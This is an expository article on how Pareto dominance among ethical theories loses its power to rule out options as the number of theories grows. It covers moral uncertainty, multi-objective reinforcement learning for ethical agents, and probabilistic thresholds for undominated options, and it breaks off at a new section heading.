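# How Pareto dominance loses discriminating power as moral objectives multiply

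## Pareto dominance across ethical theories

Pareto dominance, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a way of comparing options on more than one scale. Economists, engineers and computer scientists use it. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every scale and strictly better on at least one. An engineer comparing bridge designs by cost, weight and strength can reject a design that costs more, weighs more and carries less than another, without first deciding how much strength is worth in money.

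An *option* is an act or a policy for acting that an agent could choose, and an *objective* is a scale for scoring options. Each ethical theory can also serve as an objective. Suppose a town council has three plans to protect a riverside district from floods. It could build a levee on land it takes from the owners by compulsory purchase. It could offer every household the same terms to move away voluntarily. Or it could make that offer and fine the households that refuse. The scores below, out of ten, are illustrative.

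| Plan | Utilitarian theory (total welfare) | Rights-based theory (freedom from coercion) | Fairness-based theory (even sharing of burdens) | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | 9 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Voluntary buyouts | 6 | 8 | 7 | No |
| Buyouts with fines | 5 | 4 | 7 | Yes, by voluntary buyouts |

Voluntary buyouts dominate buyouts with fines because they score higher under two theories and the same under the third. Neither the levee nor voluntary buyouts dominates the other, since the levee does better on welfare and worse on everything else. An option is *undominated* (also called nondominated or Pareto-optimal) if no other available option dominates it. The undominated options form the undominated set, also known as the Pareto set or Pareto front, and the *undominated share* is the fraction of all options that belong to it. Here the share is two thirds.

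Let fᵢ(x) be the score of option x on objective i, where there are m objectives and n options. Then x dominates y when fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i from 1 to m, and fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for at least one j. A finite list of options always contains at least one that is undominated, because dominance cannot form a cycle and so repeatedly moving from an option to one that dominates it must eventually end. The definition uses only the order of the scores within each column, so replacing the utilitarian scores 9, 6 and 5 with 900, 6 and 5.9 changes no verdict in the last column.

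### Why dominance appeals to the morally uncertain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines *moral uncertainty* as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about morally relevant facts. A doctor who does not know whether she may ever deceive a patient for his own good is morally uncertain, while one who does not know whether a drug works is uncertain about a fact. A morally uncertain agent has some *credence*, or degree of belief, in each of several theories, but still has to act.

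One prominent proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. The agent multiplies each theory's score for an option by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. This is a form of *scalarization*, which means turning several objectives into one score. The difficulty is that the sum requires an *intertheoretic comparison*, a statement of how much a gain according to one ethical theory counts against a loss according to another.

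With a credence of one third in each theory, the voluntary buyouts in the flood example total 7 and the levee 5. But utilitarianism does not fix the unit for counting welfare. Multiplying the utilitarian column by ten changes nothing that a utilitarian cares about, yet it makes the levee win by 32 to 25. In a starker case from the encyclopedia, an agent can kill one person to save five, and she divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. What she should do depends on whether four extra deaths under utilitarianism are worse than one broken prohibition under the other theory, and it is hard to see what could make either answer true. Some theories do not supply magnitudes at all. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the categorical imperative and those that violate it, without measuring how much worse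 murder is than lying.

Dominance needs none of this. The agent asks of each theory, separately, which of two options is better, and acts on the comparison only where the answers do not conflict. She needs no exchange rate between welfare and rights. She needs no credences either, apart from the prior decision about which theories to take seriously enough to give them a column. (That decision matters more than it may seem, because a theory with a credence of 1% can block a verdict of dominance as effectively as a theory with a credence of 90%.)

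Philosophers also trust the principle enough to use it against rival rules. One rival is "My Favourite Theory", the rule of following whichever theory has the agent's highest credence, which also avoids intertheoretic comparisons. Johan Gustafsson had defended this rule but gave it up in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did so because it can recommend a sequence of actions that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every theory in which the agent has any credence. Andrew Sepielli raised much the same objection to Ted Lockhart's proposal to equalize the range of every theory's scores in each choice. Abelard Podgorski argued that views on which an agent should ignore her moral beliefs altogether will sometimes recommend dominated acts. These arguments make a good case that a sound rule must never select a dominated option, but they give no reason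 to think that avoiding dominated options is enough to guide a choice.

### Agents with a vector of moral rewards

Computer scientists encounter the same structure when they try to train agents to behave ethically. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, points out that anyone who wants to write an ethical reward has no widely accepted ethical theory to base it on.

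A single number also allows an action to be good or bad in only one respect, a drawback that Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) discuss in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to rescue a drowning child has acted rightly but owes the friend an apology, because the promise still counted. The agent needs at least two numbers to represent this.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning provides them. The reward for taking action a in state s becomes a vector with m components, and a policy π then has a separate expected total for each one:

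Jᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where rᵢ is the i-th component, t counts the time steps and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Policies are now the options and J₁ to Jₘ are the objectives, so the definition of dominance carries over without change. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the case for working this way: with each aspect of the task as its own objective, designers may get behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward.

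Designers can write the components by hand or infer them from people's conduct. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in the survival game Craftax using the game's own score as one component and a penalty of 10 for each violation, such as killing a harmless animal, as the other. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, recorded demonstrations by several experts and inferred a separate reward function to explain each expert's behaviour.

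Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, gave each ethical theory its own reward function, which they call its choice-worthiness function. They assume that every theory can score every action in every state, and that the scores carry information about magnitude as well as order. The second assumption is stronger than anything the flood table required. A policy has uncertain results, so its score is an expectation, and stretching part of the scale can change an expectation. Each theory therefore needs its own unit of measurement, though the theories still don't need a common one. Dargasz has a related worry, that rewarding an agent for outcomes fits naturally with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. A duty-based theory may lose something when a designer rewrites it as rewards.

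How a component is defined also affects which policies dominate. Singh and colleagues compared four training methods and could not tell them apart by average score and average number of violations. They then matched agents for average score and looked at the worst tenth of episodes. Agents trained to respect a limit of one violation in every episode committed 1.04 violations in those episodes, compared with 2.20 for agents trained on a weighted sum. These agents are therefore nearly equal on an objective that measures the average, but differ on one that measures the worst episodes.

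### What these proposals say about the Pareto set

The Pareto set is the natural thing to compute from a vector of moral rewards. But as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, multi-objective methods find the efficient trade-offs among competing objectives and don't determine which of the resulting policies to deploy. A credence-weighted sum could select one, but it requires a common scale. If one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the second gets more weight for no moral reason. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and duty-based ethics have a common scale.

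Ecoffet and Lehman turned to voting, with each theory as a voter whose influence depends on its credence alone. One property they want is a Pareto condition, which says that if all theories prefer action A to action B in a given state, the agent should not choose B. This is slightly weaker than a ban on dominated options, because it doesn't rule out B if even one theory is indifferent. The fairness-based theory is indifferent between the two buyout plans, so the condition would let the council impose its fines. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that a deterministic voting system can satisfy the condition and also ignore irrelevant alternatives only if one voter makes every decision. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but do not prove, that their first method, in which theories spend a limited budget of votes, fails the Pareto condition.

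More recent work still leaves open how to choose among Pareto-optimal policies. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, offer a research roadmap, without experiments, for agents that acquire stable virtues such as honesty and fairness. They assign each virtue its own reward component and propose reasoning about the Pareto set instead of a single summary number, so that the trade-offs stay visible. But they call the choice of a policy from that set "fundamentally underdetermined". Near the end they ask whether ethical guidance must collapse into one scalar reward, in which case the fault may lie in standard reinforcement learning. They suggest ways to narrow the set, such as minimum thresholds for each virtue, but someone still has to decide where to set them.

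*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that uses dominance to rule out policies but needs another method to choose among those left. In its running example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. In the simplest version, his own supply arrives in two hours, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin, he may still die, and so may she. One theory scores each death as −10, and another condemns any policy with any chance of breaking the law. Stealing at once breaks the law and has an expected score of −5 under the first theory. Waiting for both hours breaks no law and scores −8.4, since Hal survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Waiting an hour and then stealing if still alive scores 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8 and has a chance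 of breaking the law, so stealing at once dominates it. Neither of the other two policies dominates the other.

In this case, dominance removes a policy that combines delay with theft, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma of whether to steal or wait. Kolker and colleagues apply a second procedure to the surviving policies. For each possible outcome, it counts the objections that each theory would support in hindsight, weighted by probability. In a larger version of the problem, they report eight solutions with two theories of equal rank, one for Hal's interests and one for Carla's, and eight again after adding a theory that forbids stealing.

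Other designers make less use of the Pareto set. Peschl and colleagues define the Pareto frontier, then ask an expert to compare pairs of behaviours. From these comparisons their system learns weights for a weighted sum, which steers it towards one point on the frontier. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, aim to build agents that align with several moral values at once. As Knoks and Slavkovik describe the method, it ranks the values in a strict order of priority, and the agent maximizes the first, then the second, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the order never changes with the situation, whereas most philosophers think that a promise can matter less than someone's welfare in one case and more in another. So each of these systems decides by a vote, a set of weights, a ranking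 or a further round of argument, rather than by agreement among the theories.

### Two rules that rely on unanimity alone

An agent that refused all such additions could use dominance in two ways. Under the *filter rule*, it may choose any undominated option. Under the *permission rule*, it may depart from a default, such as doing nothing or carrying on as before, only for an option that dominates the default. The first stage of Kolker and colleagues' planner applies the filter rule. The permission rule distantly resembles the view of seventeenth-century Jansenist theologians that one ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. If the flood council's default is the levee, it may build the levee or offer voluntary buyouts under the filter rule, but must build the levee under the permission rule.

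Both rules depend on dominance occurring reasonably often. Optimization researchers have found that it becomes rare in *many-objective problems*, those with more than three objectives, where the share of undominated options approaches one as objectives are added. A morally uncertain agent can easily have more than three ethical theories to consider. If any possible disagreement about what to do makes two theories distinct, then according to the encyclopedia, a person may well have credence in a vast number of them, including many versions of the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, each with a slightly different formula. This raises the question of whether unanimity among ethical theories still constrains an agent when nearly all its options are undominated.

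## Why the undominated share grows with the number of theories

One option dominates another only if no theory ranks them the other way, so each added theory is another chance for dominance to fail. How quickly dominance becomes rarer as theories are added depends on how their scores are related. The easiest case to calculate assumes that the theories are independent, so knowing how one ranks two options gives no clue to how another ranks them, and that no theory scores two options equally. Real ethical theories don't fit either assumption very well, but this case gives a baseline, and most of the mathematical results start from it.

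### Two options

Take two options, A and B, and m theories. Each theory ranks A above B with probability 1/2. A dominates B only if all m theories rank A higher, which has a probability of 1/2^m, and B dominates A with the same probability. The chance that one of them dominates the other is therefore

2 × 1/2^m = 1/2^(m−1).

Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues derive this formula in their study of optimization problems, *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021). With one theory the chance is 1, because a single ranking without ties always puts one option first. It falls to 1/2 with two theories, 1/16 with five and 1/512 with ten. If a council compared a levee with voluntary buyouts under ten unrelated theories, the chance of the theories disagreeing would be 511 in 512.

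Dominance depends only on the order of each theory's scores, so the formula holds whatever the distribution of scores within each theory, as long as ties have probability zero.

Dominance can still rule out options when there are five theories, despite the figure of 1/16. An agent with many options has many pairs to compare, and an option drops out if even one rival dominates it. The share of options that survive therefore depends on both the number of options and the number of theories.

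### Ten options

Let p(m, n) be the probability that an option chosen at random from a list of n is undominated under m theories. Since every option has the same chance of being undominated, p(m, n) is also the expected undominated share. With one theory, only the top option is undominated, so p(1, n) = 1/n.

For more theories, line the options up from best to worst according to the last theory, and suppose that option x is in place u. Only the u − 1 options ahead of x can dominate it, because all those behind it do worse on the last theory. Whether one of the options ahead does dominate x now depends on the other m − 1 theories alone. The theories are independent, so x's place under the last theory carries no information about how the others rank it. For those other theories, x is just a random member of a list of u options, and it survives with probability p(m−1, u). Every place from 1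 to n is equally likely, so the answer is the average over all places:

p(m, n) = (1/n) × [p(m−1, 1) + p(m−1, 2) + … + p(m−1, n)].

Jacobovic and Zuk (2023), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give this recurrence and an equivalent closed formula. They used the recurrence for their calculations because the closed formula alternately adds and subtracts terms, which lets rounding errors spoil the result.

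With ten options and two theories, the option ranked first under one theory is undominated. The second option is undominated if it beats the first under the other theory, which has a probability of 1/2. The third has to beat both options above it, which has a probability of 1/3, and so on down to 1/10 for the last. These ten probabilities add up to 2.93, so the expected undominated share is 29%. With three theories, the expected share is the average of the two-theory shares for lists of one to ten options, which are 1, 0.75, 0.61 and so on down to 0.29. That average is 51%. Each further theory takes one more round of averaging.

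| Theories (m) | Chance that one of two given options dominates the other | Expected undominated share of ten options | Expected number of dominated options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 29% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 51% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 69% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 81% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1/64 | 94% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 99% | 0.1 |

If there are no ties, adding a theory can never lower the undominated share. A new theory can end one option's dominance over another by ranking the two the other way, but it can't create dominance where earlier theories already disagree about which option is better. The largest increases come early. Going from one theory to four makes about six more of the ten options undominated, which leaves only about three dominated.

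These figures apply to both rules that rely on unanimity alone. Under the filter rule, which allows any undominated option, an agent with ten options can expect to choose among three of them if she has two theories, and among nine or all ten if she has seven. Under the permission rule, she may leave her default only for an option that dominates it. If the default is no better or worse placed than the other options, the chance that something on the list dominates it is 1 − p(m, n), which is 71% with two theories, 19% with five and 6% with seven. Both rules therefore lose their usefulness at exactly the same rate as theories are added, until the filter rule allows almost every option and the permission rule almost never allows her to leave the default.

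### Longer lists

A policy that settles twenty yes-or-no questions is one of about a million possible policies, so it is much more likely to be dominated than an option on a list of ten. A computer could easily work through a million averages for each theory, but the results would not explain much, and there is a more direct way to see what happens.

Let x be the probability that a random rival beats a given option under every theory. If the option does better than 70% of rivals under one theory, a random rival beats it there with probability 0.3. Multiplying these probabilities for all m theories gives x. An option at the 70th percentile under each of five theories has x = 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400, and one at the median under all five has x = 1/32. The probability that none of the n − 1 rivals dominates the option is (1 − x)^(n−1).

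For a randomly chosen option, each of the m factors in x is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The product of m such numbers has the probability density (−ln x)^(m−1)/(m−1)!, where ln is the natural logarithm. Averaging the chance of survival over this density and multiplying by n gives the expected number of undominated options:

n/(m−1)! × ∫₀¹ (1−x)^(n−1) (−ln x)^(m−1) dx.

The formula goes back to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966), in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points*, "admissible" being the statisticians' word for undominated. If m stays fixed while n becomes very large, the integral yields a much simpler approximation for the expected number:

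(ln n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!.

*Maxima in Hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005) traces the approximation to Kuksa and Shor for two and three scales, and to Berezovskii and Travkin for any number. Several others later rederived it, including Bentley and colleagues in 1978.

With a million options, ln n is about 13.8. For five theories, the approximation gives 1,518 undominated options, while the exact recurrence gives about 1,880. The approximation has the right order of magnitude here, but it works only when there are many options. For ten options and five theories, it gives 1.2 undominated options, while the true average is 8.1.

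The exact figure of 1,880 is 0.19% of a million, so with five theories, lengthening the list from ten options to a million reduces the undominated share from 81% to 0.19%. Adding theories raises the share, but for any fixed number of theories, the share falls towards zero as the list grows, because each option faces more rivals that might dominate it.

The agent could lower the undominated share by thinking of more options, but the number of undominated options would rise, from about 8 to about 1,880 in this example. She could reject nearly a million policies and still have far more to choose from than before. The larger share of dominated options helps somewhat if she wants to avoid bad choices, but it doesn't help her settle on one option, which was already the difficulty with the Pareto sets that designers of ethical agents compute.

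Chance variation has little effect on these results. Bai and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of scales, the number of undominated options is approximately normally distributed around its average when the list is long. The variance grows no faster than the average, so the typical deviation becomes small relative to the average.

### Around ln n theories, a typical option becomes undominated

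Adding theories raises the undominated share and adding options lowers it. The quantity x gives a quick estimate of how these effects balance when there are many of both. It is a product of m random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so −ln x is the sum of their negative logarithms, each of which averages 1. The sum is therefore about m, and x is typically around e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. A typical option with n rivals is then dominated by about n × e^(−m) of them on average. This number is large when m is well below ln n and close to zero when m is well above it.

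Hsien-Kuei Hwang, one of the co-authors of *Maxima in Hypercubes*, worked out the transition precisely. As Jacobovic and Zuk report his result, the undominated share near m = ln n is approximately

Φ((m − ln n)/√(ln n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The share thus goes from near 0 to near 1 over a range of theories that is a few times √(ln n) wide. Hwang left open whether there was a probabilistic explanation for the change at ln n, since his own derivation was analytic. Jacobovic and Zuk offer one based on extreme value theory, the study of the largest and smallest members of random samples. They prove that if m grows faster than ln n by any constant factor above 1, the probability that a given option is undominated tends to 1, and if m grows more slowly by any constant factor below 1, the probability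 tends to 0. (Their theorem also covers scores with ties, for which the factor is different.)

For a million options, ln n is 13.8, which puts the threshold at about 14 theories. The recurrence gives these expected shares:

| Theories (m) | Expected undominated share of a million options |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0014% |
| 5 | 0.19% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 14 | 43% |
| 15 | 53% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 30 | over 99.9% |

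Hwang's formula gives a share of 52% for 14 theories, which is somewhat too high even for a list this long. The share also rises gradually around the threshold. With a million options, the agent can reject nine tenths of them at ten theories but only a tenth at twenty.

Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of n, an agent near the threshold who adds one theory must multiply her number of options by e, nearly tripling it, to keep the undominated share roughly the same. Adding ten theories would require about 22,000 times as many options. People who take moral philosophy seriously can easily add ten theories, or variants of theories, over a few years of reading, but no one can consider that many more options.

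An undominated option also need not be good. Suppose an option ranks exactly at the median under every theory. A random rival dominates it with probability 1/2^m. With a million options and five theories, about 31,000 rivals dominate it. With twenty theories, the expected number is about one. With 25, it is 0.03, so the option has a 97% chance of passing the filter rule despite being mediocre under every theory.

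### Around 2.885 ln n theories, dominated options disappear

With more than ln n theories, most options are undominated, but a long list can still contain many dominated ones. If one option in a thousand is dominated, a list of a million contains a thousand dominated options, and an agent who follows the filter rule still avoids choosing them. It takes considerably more theories to leave no option dominated.

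To estimate how many, count pairs. A list of n options has n(n−1) ordered pairs, and in each pair the first option dominates the second with probability 1/2^m. The expected number of cases of dominance is therefore n(n−1)/2^m. The number of pairs grows as the square of n, while each new theory halves the chance for every pair. The two effects balance when 2^m is about n², or

m = (2/ln 2) × ln n ≈ 2.885 ln n.

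*From Gaussian to stable and back* (Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues, 2026) uses this count of pairs to explain why the number of theories must grow as fast as the logarithm of the number of options. The paper credits the exact threshold to earlier work by Bollobás and Brightwell on chains, sequences of points in which each dominates the next. A dominated option exists whenever the list contains a chain of two.

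Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that if m exceeds the threshold of 2.885 ln n by a constant c, then for long lists the number of dominated options follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 2^(−c). This is the usual distribution for counts of rare and nearly independent events. If the margin grows without bound as n increases, the probability that any option is dominated goes to zero.

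For a million options, the threshold is 39.9 theories. With 40 theories, the expected number of dominated options is about 0.9, and the chance that none is dominated is about 40%. With 45 theories, that chance is about 97%. When none is dominated, the filter rule permits all million options, and the permission rule requires the agent to keep her default, whatever it is.

The two thresholds, 14 and 40 theories, are far apart because the average x is much larger than the typical x. A typical option has an x of around e^(−m), while the average over all options is 1/2^m. For ten theories, these are about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 1,000. A few options raise the average because they rank low under nearly every theory, so many rivals can dominate them. A typical option is unlikely to be dominated once the number of theories passes ln n, but these low-ranking options can still be dominated until the number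 reaches nearly three times that.

Even these options eventually become hard to dominate. Results by Ilienko and Jin also imply that options dominated by two or more rivals disappear at a lower threshold, roughly e × ln n − ½ ln(ln n), or about 36 theories for a million options. Between that threshold and the one at 40, a dominated option usually has only one rival that dominates it, so it would have seemed undominated if the agent hadn't thought of that rival.

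Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine how much the number of dominated options varies from one random list to another before it reaches zero. The variation mostly follows a normal distribution. But between about 2.32 and 2.46 times ln n theories, or 32 to 34 theories for a million options, it follows a distribution in which large upward jumps are more common. The jumps come from an occasional option that ranks so high under all the theories that it dominates an unusual number of others. In that range, an agent may find one plan that rules out many others, but she can't count on it.

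If an agent's policies each consist of b yes-or-no decisions, there are n = 2^b policies, and ln n is about 0.69b. A typical policy therefore becomes undominated when there are about 0.7b theories, and dominated policies disappear when there are about 2b. These thresholds assume that the scores of different policies are unrelated, which is unlikely for policies that share most of their decisions.

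### A comparison with measured shares

Allmendinger and colleagues measured the undominated share in multi-objective NK-landscapes, a standard set of artificial test problems whose policies do have decisions in common. Each option is a string of ten bits, each 0 or 1, and can be thought of as a policy that settles ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 options. For each objective, each bit has two random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each value the bit can take. An option's score on that objective is the average of the ten numbers that match its bits. NK-landscapes can also make one bit's contribution depend on other bits, but this experiment had no such interactions. The researchers generated 30 random problems and varied the number of objectives from 2 to 20.

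With two objectives, fewer than 5% of the options were Pareto-optimal. With seven the share was about 50%, and with twenty it was over 99% in every problem. For a list of 1,024 unrelated options, the recurrence gives 0.7%, 40% and 99.9%. The measured shares at seven and twenty objectives also fit the two thresholds for such a list, which are ln 1,024 = 6.9 and 2.885 × ln 1,024 = 20.0.

The measured share at seven objectives is ten percentage points higher than the recurrence gives, probably because the options share components. The chance that one of any two bit strings in these problems dominates the other is still 1/2^(m−1), so the expected number of dominated pairs is the same as for unrelated options, but the pairs are distributed less evenly. Suppose all seven objectives favour a 1 in the fourth position. Then every option with a 0 there is dominated by the otherwise identical option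 with a 1, which eliminates half of the 1,024 options. If the objectives disagree about every position, far fewer options are eliminated. In some problems, then, the same options are dominated many times over, while in others most options are not dominated at all. This leaves more undominated options on average than an even spread would.

The flood example was a small-scale case of something similar, with voluntary buyouts dominating buyouts with fines. If adding fines makes a plan no better under every theory and worse under at least one, the council can reject fines in any plan to which the same judgement applies. Agreement about a component can therefore rule out more plans than agreement about a single pair of plans, but it also becomes rare as theories multiply. The probability that independent theories all agree on a given yes-or-no decision is 1 in 64 with seven theories and about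 1 in 524,000 with twenty.

The recurrence fitted much better when Allmendinger and colleagues drew small random samples from these problems. In samples of ten options, the undominated share was about 30% with two objectives, 50% with three, over 70% with four and over 90% with six. For ten unrelated options, the recurrence gives 29%, 51%, 69% and 89%. The share was lower in larger samples, but with twelve or more objectives it stayed above 90% for every sample size they tried. The recurrence gives 90% for 1,000 options and twelve objectives.

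They also tracked how a single option's chance of being undominated changed as the number of rivals grew. With two objectives, the chance was about 70% against one random rival and less than 2% against 1,000. With more than twelve objectives, it was over 90% regardless of the number of rivals. So adding options weakens the effect of adding theories, but hardly at all once there are more than twelve theories.

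The experiment also measured how similar the Pareto-optimal options were to each other. With few objectives, two Pareto-optimal bit strings differed in far fewer positions than two random ones, so an agent who knew that a policy was undominated would also know a good deal about what it involved. With more than 13 objectives, two Pareto-optimal strings differed as much as two random ones. An agent who applied the filter rule would then learn almost nothing about what to do, even while some options were still dominated.

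The agreement with theory is less impressive than it may look, because the experiment shares most of the derivation's assumptions. The computer drew the values for each objective separately, so the objectives were independent apart from chance similarities. Allmendinger and colleagues found that even these similarities caused small but significant departures from the pairwise formula. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic holds even when options share components, but it can't show whether ethical theories behave like independent objectives.

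### What the calculation takes for granted

Independence is the least realistic of the three assumptions behind these numbers when applied to ethics. Almost every theory that people hold condemns torture for fun, and theories that often agree leave more options dominated than independent theories do. Twenty related theories may leave no more options undominated than a handful of unrelated ones. Ties also matter, especially when a theory only sorts options into permitted and forbidden. When two options tie under one theory, the remaining theories determine whether one dominates the other.

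The third assumption, that the options are a random list, is easier to overlook, and it fails when someone has prepared the list for a decision. If a council's planning staff have already removed every plan that another plan dominates, the undominated share is 100% even with two theories, because of the staff's work. Someone could also pad the list by adding a copy of each plan in which the council also demolishes an empty school for no reason. If every theory ranks the copies below the originals, at least half of the list is now dominated, however many theories there are. But the council is no closer to a decision, since the copies don't change how the originals compare with one another.

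The undominated share therefore depends on the list of options as well as on the set of theories. The figures for random lists are most informative when nobody has screened or padded the options and the options differ in many unrelated ways. They are a poorer guide when an agent can adjust a policy in small steps, such as changing a fine by one dollar, because neighbouring policies then score almost the same under every theory.

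## Agents that choose among adjustable policies

A council can set a fine at any amount, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning can change its policy by tiny degrees. Counting undominated options is not very informative in these continuous problems because, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, the undominated set is already infinite with two objectives. Further objectives add dimensions to it.

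When an agent sets a single adjustable quantity, Pareto dominance still tends to rule out a smaller share of the options as theories are added. Suppose each theory's score peaks at some fine between zero and $1,000 and falls as the fine moves away from that peak in either direction. Every fine between the lowest and highest peaks is undominated, because raising it lowers one theory's score and reducing it lowers another's. If the peaks of m theories are drawn independently and uniformly from the scale, this range covers (m−1)/(m+1) of it on average, which is a third with two theories, two thirds with five and about 90% with twenty.

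An agent that can adjust many things at once, or mix whole policies, has more ways to improve on a given policy. It helps to ask separately whether a dominating policy exists and whether such an agent would find it.

### Mixing two policies to dominate a third

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) adapts an example that White published in 1982. An agent repeatedly chooses among three actions, which score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) under two theories. If it has to repeat the same action forever, it has three policies and none of them dominates another. But if it tosses a fair coin between the first two actions each time, it averages 1.5 under both theories, which is better than the 1 it gets from the third. Alternating between the first two actions also dominates the third policy, without using chance, as long as the discount factor is above 0.5. The discount factor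 matters because the rewards under the second theory always come one step later.

Mixing therefore lets dominance rule out more policies, but it requires knowing how much better one action is than another under each theory, not just how the actions rank. If the third action scored (2, 2), the three actions would keep the same order under each theory, but the coin toss would no longer dominate it. The theories still don't need a common unit, because differences are compared only within each theory.

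The theories also have to score a gamble by its average result, and some don't. In the insulin example from Kolker and colleagues' planner, one theory rules out any policy with any chance of breaking the law. If Hal tosses a coin between stealing at once and waiting, his expected score under the other theory is −6.7, halfway between −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting, but the legal theory rates the coin toss as badly as the theft. Stealing at once therefore dominates the coin toss. Tossing a coin may also be morally objectionable in itself, and the survey gives the example of using one to decide a patient's treatment. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the usual Pareto front compares only expected returns, while other researchers have compared whole distributions of returns.

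### Undominated policies are the best under some weighting

If an agent can mix any two policies in any proportion, and each theory scores a mixture by the weighted average of its policies' scores, then the agent's achievable expected scores form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. For problems with finitely many states and actions, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that this set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses an earlier theorem that stationary policies, which choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state, can achieve every return that any policy can, so the agent can reach the whole set without randomizing between complete policies.

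Because the achievable score vectors form a convex set, every undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum of the theories' scores. If a policy with scores v is undominated, the agent can't achieve any score vector that is higher than v under every theory. These higher vectors also form a convex set, and a flat surface can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. The tilt of that surface gives a weight for each theory, and no achievable policy has a higher total than v under those weights. None of the weights can be negative, because the higher vectors include arbitrarily large scores for each theory, and a surface with a negative weight would cut through the set.

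The reverse also holds if every weight is above zero. A policy with the highest weighted total must then be undominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher total. If some weights are zero, a dominated policy can also have the highest total. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* gives an example with two actions that score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). If all the weight is on the first objective, the two actions tie, although the second dominates the first. For a polytope, the paper proves that the undominated policies are exactly those that maximize a weighted sum with every weight above zero.

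A morally uncertain agent who maximizes expected choiceworthiness weights each theory by her credence in it multiplied by an exchange rate for its units. If this method would recommend a policy for some set of credences and exchange rates, the policy is undominated, and she cannot reject it by dominance alone.

According to the survey, White and Kim proposed in 1980 to treat a problem with several objectives as if only one of them were the true objective and the agent didn't know which. The weights then represent the agent's beliefs about which objective is the true one. White and Kim wanted to reuse existing planning methods, but apart from the missing exchange rates, their approach also describes an agent who is unsure which ethical theory is correct.

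Only the ratios between weights matter, so an agent who is willing to weight m theories has m − 1 numbers to choose, and each new theory adds one more. Allmendinger and colleagues observe that the number of preference parameters usually grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. An agent who won't choose the weights has to keep every policy that some combination of weights would favour, and each new theory adds a dimension to the space of combinations. The policies that were best under positive weights on the old theories remain best when the new theory has a weight of zero, so apart from ties, they all stay undominated.

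Choosing the weights also makes randomizing unnecessary. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) notes that under a single fixed linear weighting, with no further constraints, some deterministic choice is always optimal. The weighted total of a random mixture is an average of the totals of the choices it mixes, so it can't exceed the best of them.

Mixing only slightly reduces the number of undominated options on a fixed list when there are two objectives and scores are spread evenly and independently. In *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2011) prove that on a long list of this kind, only between 1/2 and 5/6 of the undominated options are best under some linear weighting, and so stay undominated when mixing is allowed. The fraction was about 0.7 in their experiments. At that rate, a million options would leave about 14 undominated without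 mixing and about 10 with it.

Mixing makes more difference when there are more theories, but only up to a point. Suppose there are m theories, and the options' scores under each follow a standard normal distribution. Take a typical option and weight each theory by the option's score under it, or by zero if that score is negative. The option's weighted total is then about m/2. Its rivals' totals follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of about m/2, so the best of n rivals reaches about √(m ln n). Once m is above roughly 4 ln n, the option's total is higher than every rival's, so no mixture of them dominates it. For a million options, this takes about 55 theories, whereas without mixing a typical option becomes undominated at about 14. Mixing therefore lets the agent consider several times as many theories before dominance stops ruling out most options, but that number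 still grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

### If the agent may not randomize

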